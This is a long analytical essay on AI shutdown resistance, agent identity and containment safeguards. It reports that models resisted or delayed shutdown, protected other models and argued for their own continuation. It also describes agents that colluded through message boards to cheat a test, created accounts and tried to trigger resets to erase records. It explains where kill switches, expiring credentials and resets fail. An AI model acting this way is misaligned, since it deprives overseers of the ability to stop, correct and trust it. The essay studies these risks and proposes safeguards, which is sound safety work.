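Experiments in 2026 tested whether models protect one another. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other models running, and did so more often when they knew of other models in the scenario. Researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford assigned agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. In 38.3% of cases, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). One agent compared a shutdown that destroyed the other system's memory to murder.

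A case from inside OpenAI is more useful because nobody designed it as a test. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant had learned from a staff conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its own settings and completed the move to the new system.

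Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't consider this behavior misaligned, but warned that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The model behaved much like a conscientious employee before an office move. It also arranged for the work to continue, as the calculation about successors predicts.

### Telling the explanations apart

Ambiguous instructions explain most of the maths results, since clearer wording removed the resistance in all three models that Google DeepMind tested. It did not test Grok 4, which still resisted 67% of the time after Palisade told it to let the shutdown interrupt its task. That resistance is hard to attribute to confusion about what Palisade wanted.

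A habit of finishing tasks, learned in training that rewards completion, fits Grok 4 better. It also predicts the full compliance once the work was done. But ambiguity would explain that compliance too, since none remains after the task is complete. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how strongly training rewards completion and give every model the same clear instructions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises some related evidence from a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. This finding is about the models' questionnaire answers, not their behaviour.

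Neither explanation easily accounts for models that protect other models, since an agent told to switch off another system would complete its task by doing so. Imitation better explains the protective behavior. The University of California researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that training on text can produce self-preserving behaviour. The researchers trained models on short exchanges that presented continued operation as worth protecting, because a shutdown would mean losing accumulated context and unfinished work. When tested in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, with conversations of up to eight turns, the trained models also argued for their own continuation.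 In one example that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model pleaded its case but neither refused nor deceived anyone.

This shows that training text can be a cause, but it doesn't show that old science fiction is the cause in ordinary models. None of these studies tested that directly by comparing two otherwise identical models, one of them trained without stories about machines that resist.

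### Persistence without a motive

The other half of premise 5 would still hold even if every model were willing to stop. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AIs: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes or intentions. For example, a liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke does this without any plan to reach the animal's liver.

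Hendrycks is mainly concerned with competition between companies and between armies, which would adopt and copy the most effective agents. Some of these agents would make themselves hard to switch off, for example by becoming part of a power grid or a financial system. But people choose the agents in that scenario, and they can also choose obedient ones. A company whose agent blackmailed an executive would presumably stop using it. Customers' choices could therefore favour agents that stop when told, at least where customers can see what the agents do.

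Nobody makes such choices about agents left on unattended machines, so which agents remain there depends more on their durability. Suppose 1,000 agents are left running. Each month, 990 of them have a 50% chance of surviving, and the other ten, perhaps because of a forgotten scheduled task, have a 90% chance. On average, about three agents remain after a year, and more than 90% of the expected survivors come from the group of ten. No agent tried to survive, and about 997 are gone, but somebody who found the remaining few might conclude that agents are good at surviving.

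This filtering alone leaves fewer agents every month. For agents to become better at persisting, the survivors also have to produce successors that inherit the traits that helped them survive. Persona replicators could do this easily, because an agent can copy their text files exactly and edit them. The LessWrong post that described persona replication in March 2026 points out that such agents could also redesign themselves deliberately rather than rely on chance. Its author was more cautious in the comments, noting that many evolutionary lineages die out. Much would depend on how well the agents hid from model providers and how often their changes were improvements.

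Spore.fun's agents met all three of Lewontin's conditions. They inherited settings, soon began to differ, and reproduced only if their tokens sold well. All 13 descendants still disappeared. Selection can't improve a population that dies out first, so the argument also depends on premise 4, that agents are copied faster than they are removed.

The best example of persistence without a motive is the Mozi botnet, which is not an AI and has no goals. In 2025 it was infecting about as many machines as before its takedown, apparently with nobody running it. It hadn't changed either, so a replicator can persist for years without evolving.

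### How much of premise 5 remains

An agent with unfinished work has a reason to avoid being stopped, and some models have acted on that reason when their instructions did not rule it out. For most tasks the reason disappears once the work is done, but it lasts much longer for an agent with an open-ended job, such as answering a company's email or earning the money for its own servers.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July behaved like agents trying to pass a test. They backed up their notes but, as far as OpenAI reported, not their weights. No experiment or incident so far has shown a model that values its own survival apart from any task, though a mild preference of that kind would be hard to detect in tests whose results depend so strongly on wording.

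The selection half of the argument is sound but depends on premise 4. If defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear, selection only determines which copies are removed last. If copying is much faster than removal, the copies persist even without a motive to keep running. A motive matters most when the two rates are close, because an agent that hides, or prepares a successor before each shutdown, could turn a slowly shrinking population into a growing one.

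## What would an agent count as its own survival?

What an agent would do to survive depends on what it treats as itself. A person's body, memories and character normally end together, but an agent's parts can be separated and copied. Its weights remain in a data centre after a session closes, its memory files can move to another model, and a hundred copies can run at once. An agent that prepares a successor before each shutdown, for example, is protecting something other than the process running at that moment.

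### Five candidates for the self

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several views of where a language model's mind would be, if it had one. On one view, each conversation contains a separate mind. On another, the mind is a persona that the same model can take on in many conversations. In the paper's example, someone starts a fresh conversation and steers the model back to a persona called Aura. The new Aura has the old one's character but none of its memories. According to the paper, this is a significant disadvantage of counting the two as one mind, but it would also be strange for a mind to end with each conversation while the machinery behind it persists. An OpenClaw agent is the opposite case, because its memories carry over in text files while its owner can replace the model.

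What an agent counts as its own survival matters to containment if the agent acts as if something should continue, whether or not it has a mind. The table lists five things it might protect, assuming it gives survival any weight.

| What the agent identifies with | What would end it | What switching off one machine means | Behaviour to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | The end of the session, even with the work finished | The end, if the run depends on that machine | Puts off finishing; takes no comfort from copies |
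| Its weights | Deletion of every copy of the file, and perhaps retraining | Nothing, while the file exists elsewhere | Accepts the end of a session but resists deletion |
| A persona with its memory files | Loss of the files, or of every model that can use them | Nothing, if there is a recent backup | Backs up its files, accepts a new model, resists changes to its memory |
| A family of copies | Loss of the last copy | The loss of one member | Makes more copies and gives some up to protect the rest |
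| A shared project | The project's failure or cancellation | A delay | Hands over its notes, works with unrelated models, accepts its own end |

An agent might care about several of these at once. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement didn't share its values. Its weights would have gone out of use whatever the replacement's values were, so it seems to have been arguing partly to preserve its own values.

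### Parfit on copying and division

The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through similar cases for people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. A later version of the machine leaves the original alive. In another case, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life.

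The man can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But if only one transplant had worked, most people would say he had survived, and Parfit thought a second success could hardly make the outcome as bad as death. He concluded that survival matters because of the links of memory, intention and character between the earlier person and a later one, rather than because of identity. These links can be stronger or weaker, and they can lead to more than one person.

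On this view, if somebody copies an agent's files to a second server, each copy keeps most of what matters in the agent's survival. Shutting down one copy a minute later loses almost nothing, but shutting it down after a year of separate work loses a year of memories. An older backup is therefore worth less to the agent than a recent one. Spore.fun's agents Adam and Eve had already diverged after about two weeks.

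Many philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion, and some would say the traveller dies in the scanner. Parfit was also asking what people have reason to care about, and the answer to that question doesn't settle what a trained model will try to protect.

### Whether a self-image changes behaviour

Some experiments suggest that how a model sees itself affects how it behaves. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a post about the Hugging Face incident, summarises the evidence in *The Artificial Self* by Douglas and colleagues. They found that language models can identify with their weights, a single instance, a persona or a whole family of models, and that which one they identify with affects decisions relevant to safety. This identity can shift easily, even during a conversation on an unrelated topic, if the user holds a particular theory of what an AI is.

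*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends one of these experiments, in which models rate possible switches to another identity. Some models preferred to keep a self-contradictory identity that their instructions had given them, even when they could switch to a coherent one. This preference was weaker in more capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. An operator therefore can't deduce an agent's idea of itself from how it is built. A few lines in its instructions may matter more, which gives some influence to the operator, but also to anyone else who can write to the agent's memory.

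Being copied or rolled back also changes an agent's strategic position. Suppose an employer wants to know whether an agent would take a bribe. The employer can restore the agent to the same saved state and make a thousand different offers, none of which the agent will remember when it gets the next. A human employee would soon notice. Because the agent can't tell the first offer from the thousandth, each decision works more like a rule for every situation that looks the same. An agent that intended to resist shutdown would have to treat any good opportunity to do so as a possible test.

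The resets during the July incident rolled some of OpenAI's agents back in this way. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents tried, apparently without success, to cause a reset in order to remove the record that they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. An agent that identified with its memories would have had a reason to avoid a reset.

### Does confinement give an agent a reason to resist?

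If an agent identifies with a family of copies, its reason to defend any one computer depends on how many others it has. An agent on thousands of computers can ignore the loss of a few. As people shut down more of them, each remaining computer becomes more valuable to the agent, until it has a strong reason to fight for the last one. A tightly confined agent has only one computer from the start, so it has that reason from the start too. By this argument, confinement paradoxically helps create the resistance it is supposed to guard against, and an agent with more freedom would be less dangerous.

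Suppose the agent cares only that at least one copy survives the month, and each copy independently has a 50% chance of being deleted. With *n* copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.5^*n*. Making one copy completely safe would remove that risk, so the agent would give up at most 0.5^*n* of its goal to do so.

| Copies | Most the agent would give up to make one copy safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
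| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The incentive falls quickly only for an agent with this goal. An agent that identifies with a single run has one run to lose, however many others exist. The incentive also doesn't fall for an agent that values the amount of work its copies do. If each copy answers 500 emails a day, closing one means 500 fewer answers a day, whether there were two copies or a thousand.

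The calculation also assumes that copies are deleted independently. If there is a further 5% chance that a single action will delete all ten copies, much as German police deleted most of the Emotet botnet, the agent would give up about 5% of its goal to prevent that action, roughly fifty times what it would give up to protect one machine. A widespread agent might therefore let any one owner switch off a copy but still oppose a shared patch or an agreement between hosting companies to remove it.

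The weakest step in the argument is the conclusion that an agent should have more freedom. An agent's danger depends on what it can do as well as how strongly it is motivated. An agent that would give up half its goal to survive, but is confined to a sealed machine, may do less harm than one that has copies in ten countries and little interest in defending them. Those copies could also do a lot of damage through their ordinary work, without resisting anyone.

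Spreading also weakens shutdown as a means of control. An off switch stops whatever the agent is doing, and the possibility of being switched off may give the agent a reason to behave. If the agent has ten copies and identifies with all of them, switching off one machine leaves nine at work. The agent would hardly be threatened by this, so it would probably put up little resistance.

The argument is right that a confined agent that wants to survive has a reason to make a second copy, and that the first copy outside the boundary is worth far more to it than the hundredth. But the developer could provide that second copy by keeping the weights in storage, where they can't act.

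### Agents that risked their own runs

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' joint attempts to cheat the test in July relied on agents volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chances. A leading agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left.

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that volunteered for them. Agent 53927 agreed to try something that might reset its environment and promised to report the result. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned one another not to repeat the test.

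In another case, a volunteer had permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". This meant risking the permanent loss of the program it was supposed to hack, and with it almost any chance of completing its task. Despite the name, the experiment did not put the agent itself at risk of death.

Several volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer improperly and expected to fail. The agents called this being "poisoned". One poisoned agent, EARLY[big], hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then agreed to end its run early. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, KAM1196A, tried to delay a promised experiment by two hours, but decided to keep its promise after a peer argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The investigators couldn't establish whether it followed through.

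Agent 49903, which had a good chance of passing, made the opposite choice. It had invented one of these experiments and prepared to run it on itself. It called the experiment off minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high for the likely benefit.

This pattern requires little altruism. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes of its own to gain one expected pass for the group. It should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than a fiftieth of its own.

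The agents also arranged for their work to outlast them. For example, PHASEONE10841, the founder of the main message board, handed its research to PHASEONE[big]. The newer agent called PHASEONE10841 "my predecessor" in its reasoning, but had chosen a different name to distinguish itself. The older agent was still running, and later that day it tested a technique others had developed. In a rarer arrangement, two agents agreed to look after each other's stored files in case either crashed.

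This is fairly good evidence that many of these agents didn't put preserving their own run above everything else. Every run was going to end once the agent submitted its answer or used up its budget, so a volunteer gave up only some remaining time and a chance of passing.

We know much less about what the agents were protecting instead. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that they came to see themselves as members of a collective and passed this identity on through the board. A commenter on the post proposed that agents help others in the hope of getting help back. That fits the agreement about stored files, but a volunteer whose run is about to end can't be helped in return. The agents may also have been following orders, since some took requests on the board as instructions. Or they may have been applying habits from training in teamwork. If training rewarded a team's total score,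 it could have taught agents to give up their own scores.

Nearly all the agents ran on the same research model, so an agent that volunteered to help was usually helping others with its own weights. Its behavior would have looked much the same whether it was loyal to those weights or to the project. To tell which, researchers could let an agent choose between helping a copy of itself that is working on an unrelated task and helping a different model that is working on the same task as the agent.

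### What agents write about their own survival

Moltbook, the social network for agents, might show what agents think about their survival. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, analysed 357 of its posts and 2,526 replies related to science. Posts about the agents' own memory, learning and self-reflection were common, and posts about consciousness and being an AI were well received. Posts on human culture got less attention.

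These texts are weak evidence of what the agents would do to survive. Wieczorek studied OpenClaw agents, whose text files record whether an agent identifies as an AI or as something else. The agent fills this in during its first conversation with its user, so a post about fearing deletion may reflect the user's choices or the template as much as any tendency of the model. The site also rewards popular posts with points, and language models were trained on a great deal of human writing about death. Wieczorek cites earlier studies that found the discussions shallow, with most posts getting few replies.

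Models are also unreliable when they describe themselves. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (Prestes) reports that they often contradict themselves about their memory, identity and internal states. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found a strong bias in their own favour in four widely used models, over about 20,000 queries. But a model can favour itself in a word-association task without trying to keep running. An agent that gave up part of its task to back up its memory files would be better evidence than posts about mortality.

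### Keeping the weights of retired models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. It also cited users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

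Anthropic also records models' preferences in retirement interviews, without promising to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026, is still available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form to light the way for future models". Taken at face value, this hope is closer to the last row of the table than to a wish for stored weights. But Anthropic warns that the context of an interview, and a model's trust in the company, can bias the answers.

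Whether the promise to preserve a model's weights reduces resistance depends on what the model is trying to protect. The promise should help most with a model that identifies with its weights, provided the model knows about the promise and believes it. It offers less to a persona with years of memories, because the weights don't include what a particular agent learned on the job. It offers nothing to an agent that resists only because it wants to finish a task. For that agent, a promise that someone else will complete the work would be more useful.

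A stored model also isn't running. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested running old models from time to time, which would better satisfy a wish to continue than storage alone. Anthropic writes on its *Model deprecations* page that it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it sets no date.

Researchers could test the promise by repeating shutdown experiments and telling the model, in different runs, that its weights will be kept, that its memory files will be kept, or that another agent will finish the task. The assurance that reduced resistance most would also indicate what the model was protecting. These experiments would need instructions under which the model sometimes resists shutdown. Gemini complied every time under the clearest instructions in Google DeepMind's test, so an assurance could not have improved that result.

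*On model weight preservation* objects to the whole approach, arguing that a company that needs a policy to avoid provoking an AI should never have deployed that AI. This is a reasonable standard for new models, but it doesn't help with models already in use, and storing a model's weights costs little.

The essay's other, more serious objection is that a company might discover after release that a model can help people build biological weapons. If the company kept the weights, a thief could steal them or another AI could copy them out, so it might need to delete them and shouldn't promise to keep them. One reader proposed keeping such a model offline for study and deleting it on a fixed date. OpenAI chose something similar for the research model behind most of the July attack. It told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research. A model that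 identified with its weights could count this as survival, even though it could no longer do anything.

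## What should safety engineers do if the boundary cannot be relied on?

OpenAI could lock away the research model behind most of the July attack because it held every copy of the weights. Engineers responsible for an ordinary agent rarely have that much control. They may discover that a boundary has failed only after the agent has left things on other people's systems.

Safety engineers can put safeguards at the boundary, in the things the agent depends on (such as credentials and computing power), in the dispositions that training gives it, and in the wider environment of providers, manufacturers and governments. How much each safeguard still helps depends on whether the agent has only broken out, in which case its developer can still switch off the machines it runs on, or has fully escaped.

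| Where the safeguard sits | Examples | After a breakout | After a full escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the boundary | A checked list of everything the agent can affect; resets that include outside stores | Limits further damage and shows which systems need cleaning | Shows responders where to look for traces, but stops nothing |
| In what the agent depends on | Expiring credentials; fixed budgets | Stops the agent when nobody renews them | Cuts off whatever the agent hasn't replaced |
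| In the agent's dispositions | Training to accept shutdown | The agent may stop when told, or turn back by itself | May still work in a copy of the same weights, if an order can reach it |
| In the wider environment | Customer checks, repaired devices, shutdown orders, investigations | Protects third parties and helps to find the cause | Provides most of the remaining ways to find and stop copies |

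### Listing effects instead of banning tools

Engineers often restrict software by banning certain commands or tools by name. Takashita tested this approach on his own trading program, in which an AI component must never place an order or change the user's figures. The program's existing test used a deny-list, searching for forbidden names in the file where the AI component starts.

Takashita wrote a reachability check to replace it. He listed the dangerous things the program can do and which of them each entry point is allowed to do. The checker follows every chain of function calls it can find from each entry point, and fails the program if a chain leads to something the list doesn't allow for that entry point. It also won't run if the code writes to a destination missing from the list.

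He then planted eight holes in a copy of the program. The reachability check caught all eight and the deny-list caught two. The deny-list couldn't detect a forbidden call one step away from the file it searched. It also included a name that appeared nowhere in the program and omitted the functions that actually placed and sold orders.

Eight holes planted by the checker's own author make a small test. On a second program, the checker first reported three entry points with access to something dangerous, and it found all 11 only after Takashita repaired two faults in it. Writing the map was still useful in itself. The trading program's documentation said that the AI never bought anything without approval, but the map revealed a monitoring component that bought without approval on a practice account.

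Lists of agents' tool names have the same problem. Takashita returned to the coding agent whose 143 tools he had inventoried. For each of ten kinds of effect, he removed every tool with that effect from the list except the shell, a general tool for running commands. The shell could still produce five of the effects. It couldn't send messages, publish, change outside services, schedule later activity or start other agents, because it had no credentials for them.

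Those five are also among the six ways this agent's activity could outlast a reset. The sixth is changing the code repository. An engineer could therefore close most of these channels by removing the named tools and keeping their credentials away from the shell, but the agent could then no longer do work that needs them. The inventory relies on the agent's own reading of its tools, so the engineer would have to test whether these changes actually close the channels.

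For an email agent, the engineer would list whom it can write to, which records it can change, how much money it can move, and what it can start or schedule. Each of these needs a check at a point no tool can bypass, such as the mail server.

The same list is useful for resets because it shows which outside stores remain untouched when the session is wiped. A thorough reset returns all of them to the same earlier date and replaces every password the agent could have read. If the engineer restores the memory folder but forgets the scheduler, an old task can still start the agent with old instructions.

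### An agent that stops unless somebody renews it

Most off switches work only if somebody notices a problem and uses them. An engineer can avoid this dependence by giving the agent credentials that expire unless a person renews them.

Suppose the email agent needs four keys: one for its model, one for the mailbox, one for paying refunds and one for its server. All four expire at nine each morning. At half past eight, an employee reads a summary of the previous day's activity and renews the keys with a physical device that the agent can't operate. At ten on Monday, the agent starts copying customer files to an outside website, and nobody notices. On Tuesday morning, the employee sees an unfamiliar address in the summary and doesn't renew the keys. At nine the agent loses access to all four services and stops, 23 hours after it started copying the files. It would also have stopped at nine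 if the employee had been off sick, because nobody would have renewed the keys.

Expiring keys therefore stop an agent whose owner has died or lost interest, provided that the agent depends on services that check its keys, but they don't stop one whose keys an employee renews without reading the summaries. If the keys last *T* hours, breakouts begin at random times, and each review catches one with probability *c*, the average time until the agent stops is *T*(1/*c* − 1/2). With 24-hour keys, that is 18 hours if the employee catches 80% of breakouts, 36 hours at 50%, and nine and a half days at 10%. Shorter-lived keys reduce the delay only if the employee reads the extra summaries just as carefully.

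The mail, model and other service providers must refuse expired keys themselves, because an agent might alter a check in its own software. The agent must also be unable to create new accounts for itself, which OpenAI's agents did in July.

Engineers should set a fixed limit on how many agents can be started, shared by an agent and all its descendants. Refusing most requests doesn't prevent growth if each agent still gets more than one successor on average. Suppose the email agent may start 20 helpers a day to read attachments. If every helper can also start 20, three generations add up to 8,420 agents (20 + 400 + 8,000). If they all share the original limit, the total is 20.

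Some companies already have part of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, but has to know that something is wrong. OpenAI's new procedure comes closer to stopping agents by default. After an alert about a dangerous agent, responders must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the evaluation they let continue on 27 June. OpenAI eventually wants to automate shutdown in severe cases.

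After a full escape, expiry cuts off only what the agent still gets from others. An agent that runs its own copy of a model has no model key to lose. It would still lose access to the mailbox and refunds, so it could no longer act in the firm's name.

Two proposals would extend expiry to the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar plan, in which a regulator might have to renew a certificate held beside the chip. An escaped copy on such a chip would stop when the licence ran out. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build them into all the most advanced chips. Such licensing would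 not cover older chips or the cheap TV boxes on which Anthropic ran a model.

### Training an agent to let every copy stop

An agent that accepts the loss of one machine may still resist losing them all, especially if it identifies with a family of copies. Training therefore has to cover orders to shut down every copy and cancel any successor or restart the agent has arranged.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code will guide model development in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules.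 OpenAI's agents would have behaved very differently in July if they had followed that last rule, since many of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible.

The code is so far a statement of intent, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) had already listed loss of control among the risks the company assesses its models for. The framework defines loss of control as a model undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

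Training of this kind has known limits. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, no model sabotaged safety research unprompted. The results were more worrying when testers gave models a record of earlier reasoning and actions in which sabotage had already begun. An agent that works in sessions is in a similar position whenever it loads its old notes. If the finding applies there too, an agent that would never start evading shutdown might continue an evasion plan it found in its notes.

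Other training can also work against the disposition, as when OpenAI's research model learned to use message boards. The disposition is in the model's weights, so a persona that moves to a different model loses it, and anyone who has the weights can try to train it away. Because training is unreliable, developers also monitor what their agents do.

An agent must also be able to check that a shutdown order comes from someone authorised to give it, for example by verifying a cryptographic signature. Otherwise, anyone who could message the email agent could shut it down.

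An agent's willingness to shut down is the only safeguard that is copied along with its weights, so it might still work after a full escape. But it is hard to deliver a shutdown order to copies that nobody can find. Developers could instead train agents to stop whenever they can't confirm that they still have permission to run, which would be a trained equivalent of the expiring key. These agents would often stop needlessly because of a poor connection.

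### Safeguards that other people control

Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can stop them all. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole. The third tier is the open internet, which has no central authority. At each step, the organisation that deployed the agent holds fewer of the controls. An email agent is on the open internet as soon as it writes to a stranger, even if the firm manages it as an internal tool.

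Cloud companies and model providers can check their customers for escaped agents, which may be renting a machine or a model. Many cloud companies already verify identities, which was an obstacle for the models in RepliBench. California's SB 1047 would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have such checks, as Lawfare explains, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Customer checks wouldn't catch an agent running on hijacked devices or on a server that a human supporter rented in their own name.

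*Identifying agents.* Websites have no common standard for checking which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues count this among the gaps that standards bodies need to fill. A standard would have helped the owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used. But an agent could avoid the check by posing as a person, unless websites also made people identify themselves.

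*Repaired devices.* Manufacturers already update many computers and phones automatically, but often not the cheap household devices that a small replicator could use.

*Authority to order a shutdown.* The US government has already used a law meant for other purposes to force a company to withdraw AI models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's account of the case. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic can't verify the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over leading models and no coherent legal standard for using it.

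Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee.

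Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but as written it probably wouldn't have covered that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems a company doesn't offer to others, and the attack came out of a test that mostly used an unreleased model. An order to a developer also has no effect on copies the developer can't switch off. To reach those copies, a government would need the cooperation of hosting companies, internet providers and other countries, since the emergency measures RAND studied are mostly impractical.

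*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Deciding what to shut off is especially hard when thousands of firms use the same model, because stopping one firm's agent may not be enough and stopping the model would stop every firm's agents.

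*Independent investigation.* Engineers can't choose the right repair until they know why an agent misbehaved. A confused agent may need only clearer instructions, while one that knew it was cheating probably needs different training. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intentions. In most published cases, closer study has found a benign explanation.

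The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal METR published on 28 July for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. To do this, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests narrower reports in the meantime. METR's survey in May recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

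The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues met only part of this standard, since it couldn't cover the model's training or include new runs of the model. OpenAI could also have refused them access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams note that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such a case, and they propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

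### A containment claim that somebody could check

The statement that an agent is "contained" is hard to test, because it doesn't specify where, for how long or against what. A more useful claim names the boundary, the period, the channels it covers and the time needed for removal. For the email agent, with invented details, it might read:

- *Boundary:* The agent runs on two named servers, uses one provider's model and holds four keys, all of which expire daily.
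- *Period:* The claim holds from 1 to 31 January 2027, including times when the agent is idle. It lapses earlier if anyone gives the agent a new tool or key.
- *Channels covered:* Email to existing customers, refunds of up to $50, the customer database, the memory folder, the session log, scheduled tasks, and up to 20 helper agents a day in total. The claim doesn't cover what recipients, or their agents, do with an email after delivery.
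- *Time needed for removal:* After an alarm, staff can stop the agent and its helpers within 15 minutes. Without an alarm, they stop within 24 hours unless an employee renews the keys. Staff can then restore every store the firm owns within four hours and warn affected customers within two days. They can't delete delivered email.

The period has to include idle time because an agent with nothing running may still have a task scheduled for the next morning. Whoever lists the channels has to ask what each connection allows. An accurate list for OpenAI's test in July would have included the package server, and an engineer adding it to the list might have asked whether agents could leave text there for one another.

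Whether the removal time is short enough depends on how fast the thing being removed can spread. Two days would be quick against a replicator that doubled every three days, but would have been far too slow against the July message board, which grew within hours.

Staff can test such a claim by stopping the agent without warning and timing the full removal. A firm that has never held a drill like this has no evidence for its removal time. But even 30 successful drills in a row would show only that the procedure fails less than about 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. Drills with a cooperative agent are also weak evidence of how the procedure would work on one that is trying to stay running.

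### What the safeguards cost

If a careful review before each daily renewal takes ten minutes, a firm with 200 agents needs more than 33 hours of reviewing every day, which is the work of at least four people. Many firms would probably hurry the reviews, and hurried reviews are the ones that let an agent run for nine days. If staff forget to renew an agent on 1% of days, it is unavailable for about four days a year. An email agent's customers can wait, but a hospital that relied on agents would need people or simpler software ready to take over.

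Keeping enough records to trace what an agent did can harm privacy. Jenkins and colleagues describe a medical agent that must be auditable because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They also mention a security agent that monitors the devices in a home and must itself be monitored, which creates a second set of records that somebody could misuse. They suggest layered audit trails, limits on who can read incident records, and separate retention rules for routine data and regulatory evidence. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but investigators can't examine records that a firm has deleted, so somebody has to decide how much evidence to give up.

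The most difficult drawback is the power a government gains. It can create the chokepoint that the structural argument's third premise assumes is missing, for example through chip licences or a general shutdown power, but it then has power over everyone who uses the same chips or models. Commerce's order in June, for example, was directed at foreign nationals but cut off everybody. A shutdown system would also be an attractive target for hackers and hostile states. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the claim in its title, which seems exaggerated. A law could reduce the danger by limiting each order to a named system and requiring a court's approval to extend it beyond a few days.

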